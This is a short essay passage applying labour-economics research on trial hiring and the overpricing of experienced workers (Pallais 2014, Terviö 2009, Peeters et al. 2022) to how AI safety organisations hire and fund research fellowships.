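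A newcomer could compensate an employer for trying them out by working for very little at first. Some do this by spending months on unpaid projects, but people without savings can't. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, argues that firms will hire too few inexperienced workers whenever hiring them publicly reveals their ability and the workers can't compensate the firm for revealing it.

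Pallais tested this in an online marketplace by hiring 952 randomly chosen workers and giving them public evaluations, some detailed and some coarse. These workers later had substantially better employment and higher earnings than similar workers she hadn't hired. Because she chose them at random, differences in ability can't explain the gap. Detailed evaluations helped more than coarse ones. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market as a whole exceeded the cost of the experiment, so some of these workers had probably been unemployed only because nobody had tried them.

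The experiment supports both trials and structured testimonials, since workers gained from being hired and from having someone describe their work in detail. But trying out a researcher is much more expensive than hiring someone for a small online job, and it takes supervision that the field can't easily buy. Hiring at random would also be wasteful in AI safety, where employers can at least exclude people who can't program.

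Employers' differing incentives may help explain who runs fellowships. Anthropic pays well enough to keep many of the good people it finds, so it recovers more of a fellowship's cost than a small nonprofit whose best fellow leaves for Anthropic. MATS trains people mainly for other employers and relies on donors, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy.

When employers avoid trying out newcomers, they compete for people who already have a record. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) presents a model in which firms bid too much for known workers, and moderately talented people keep jobs that should go to newcomers, some of whom would turn out to be much better. Hiring a newcomer is riskier than hiring a known worker, but an employer can replace a newcomer who disappoints with another and may keep one who excels for decades.

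Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, looked for this pattern in four decades of detailed performance records from one such market. More than a fifth of the experienced people firms hired had shown less ability than the average recent newcomer. About 40% fell below the standard that would have maximized the workforce's average ability in the long run. Replacing them with newcomers would have raised that average by about 0.1 standard deviations, a fairly small gain.

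The gain could be larger in AI safety if the best researchers are worth many times as much as ordinary ones, or smaller if there is nobody to train the newcomers. Employers could start to test this by having the same reviewers assess anonymised projects by recent fellows and by the experienced people they hired that year. If a fifth of the experienced hires did worse than the average fellow, a few of those posts should probably have gone to fellows, even allowing for the extra supervision fellows need.
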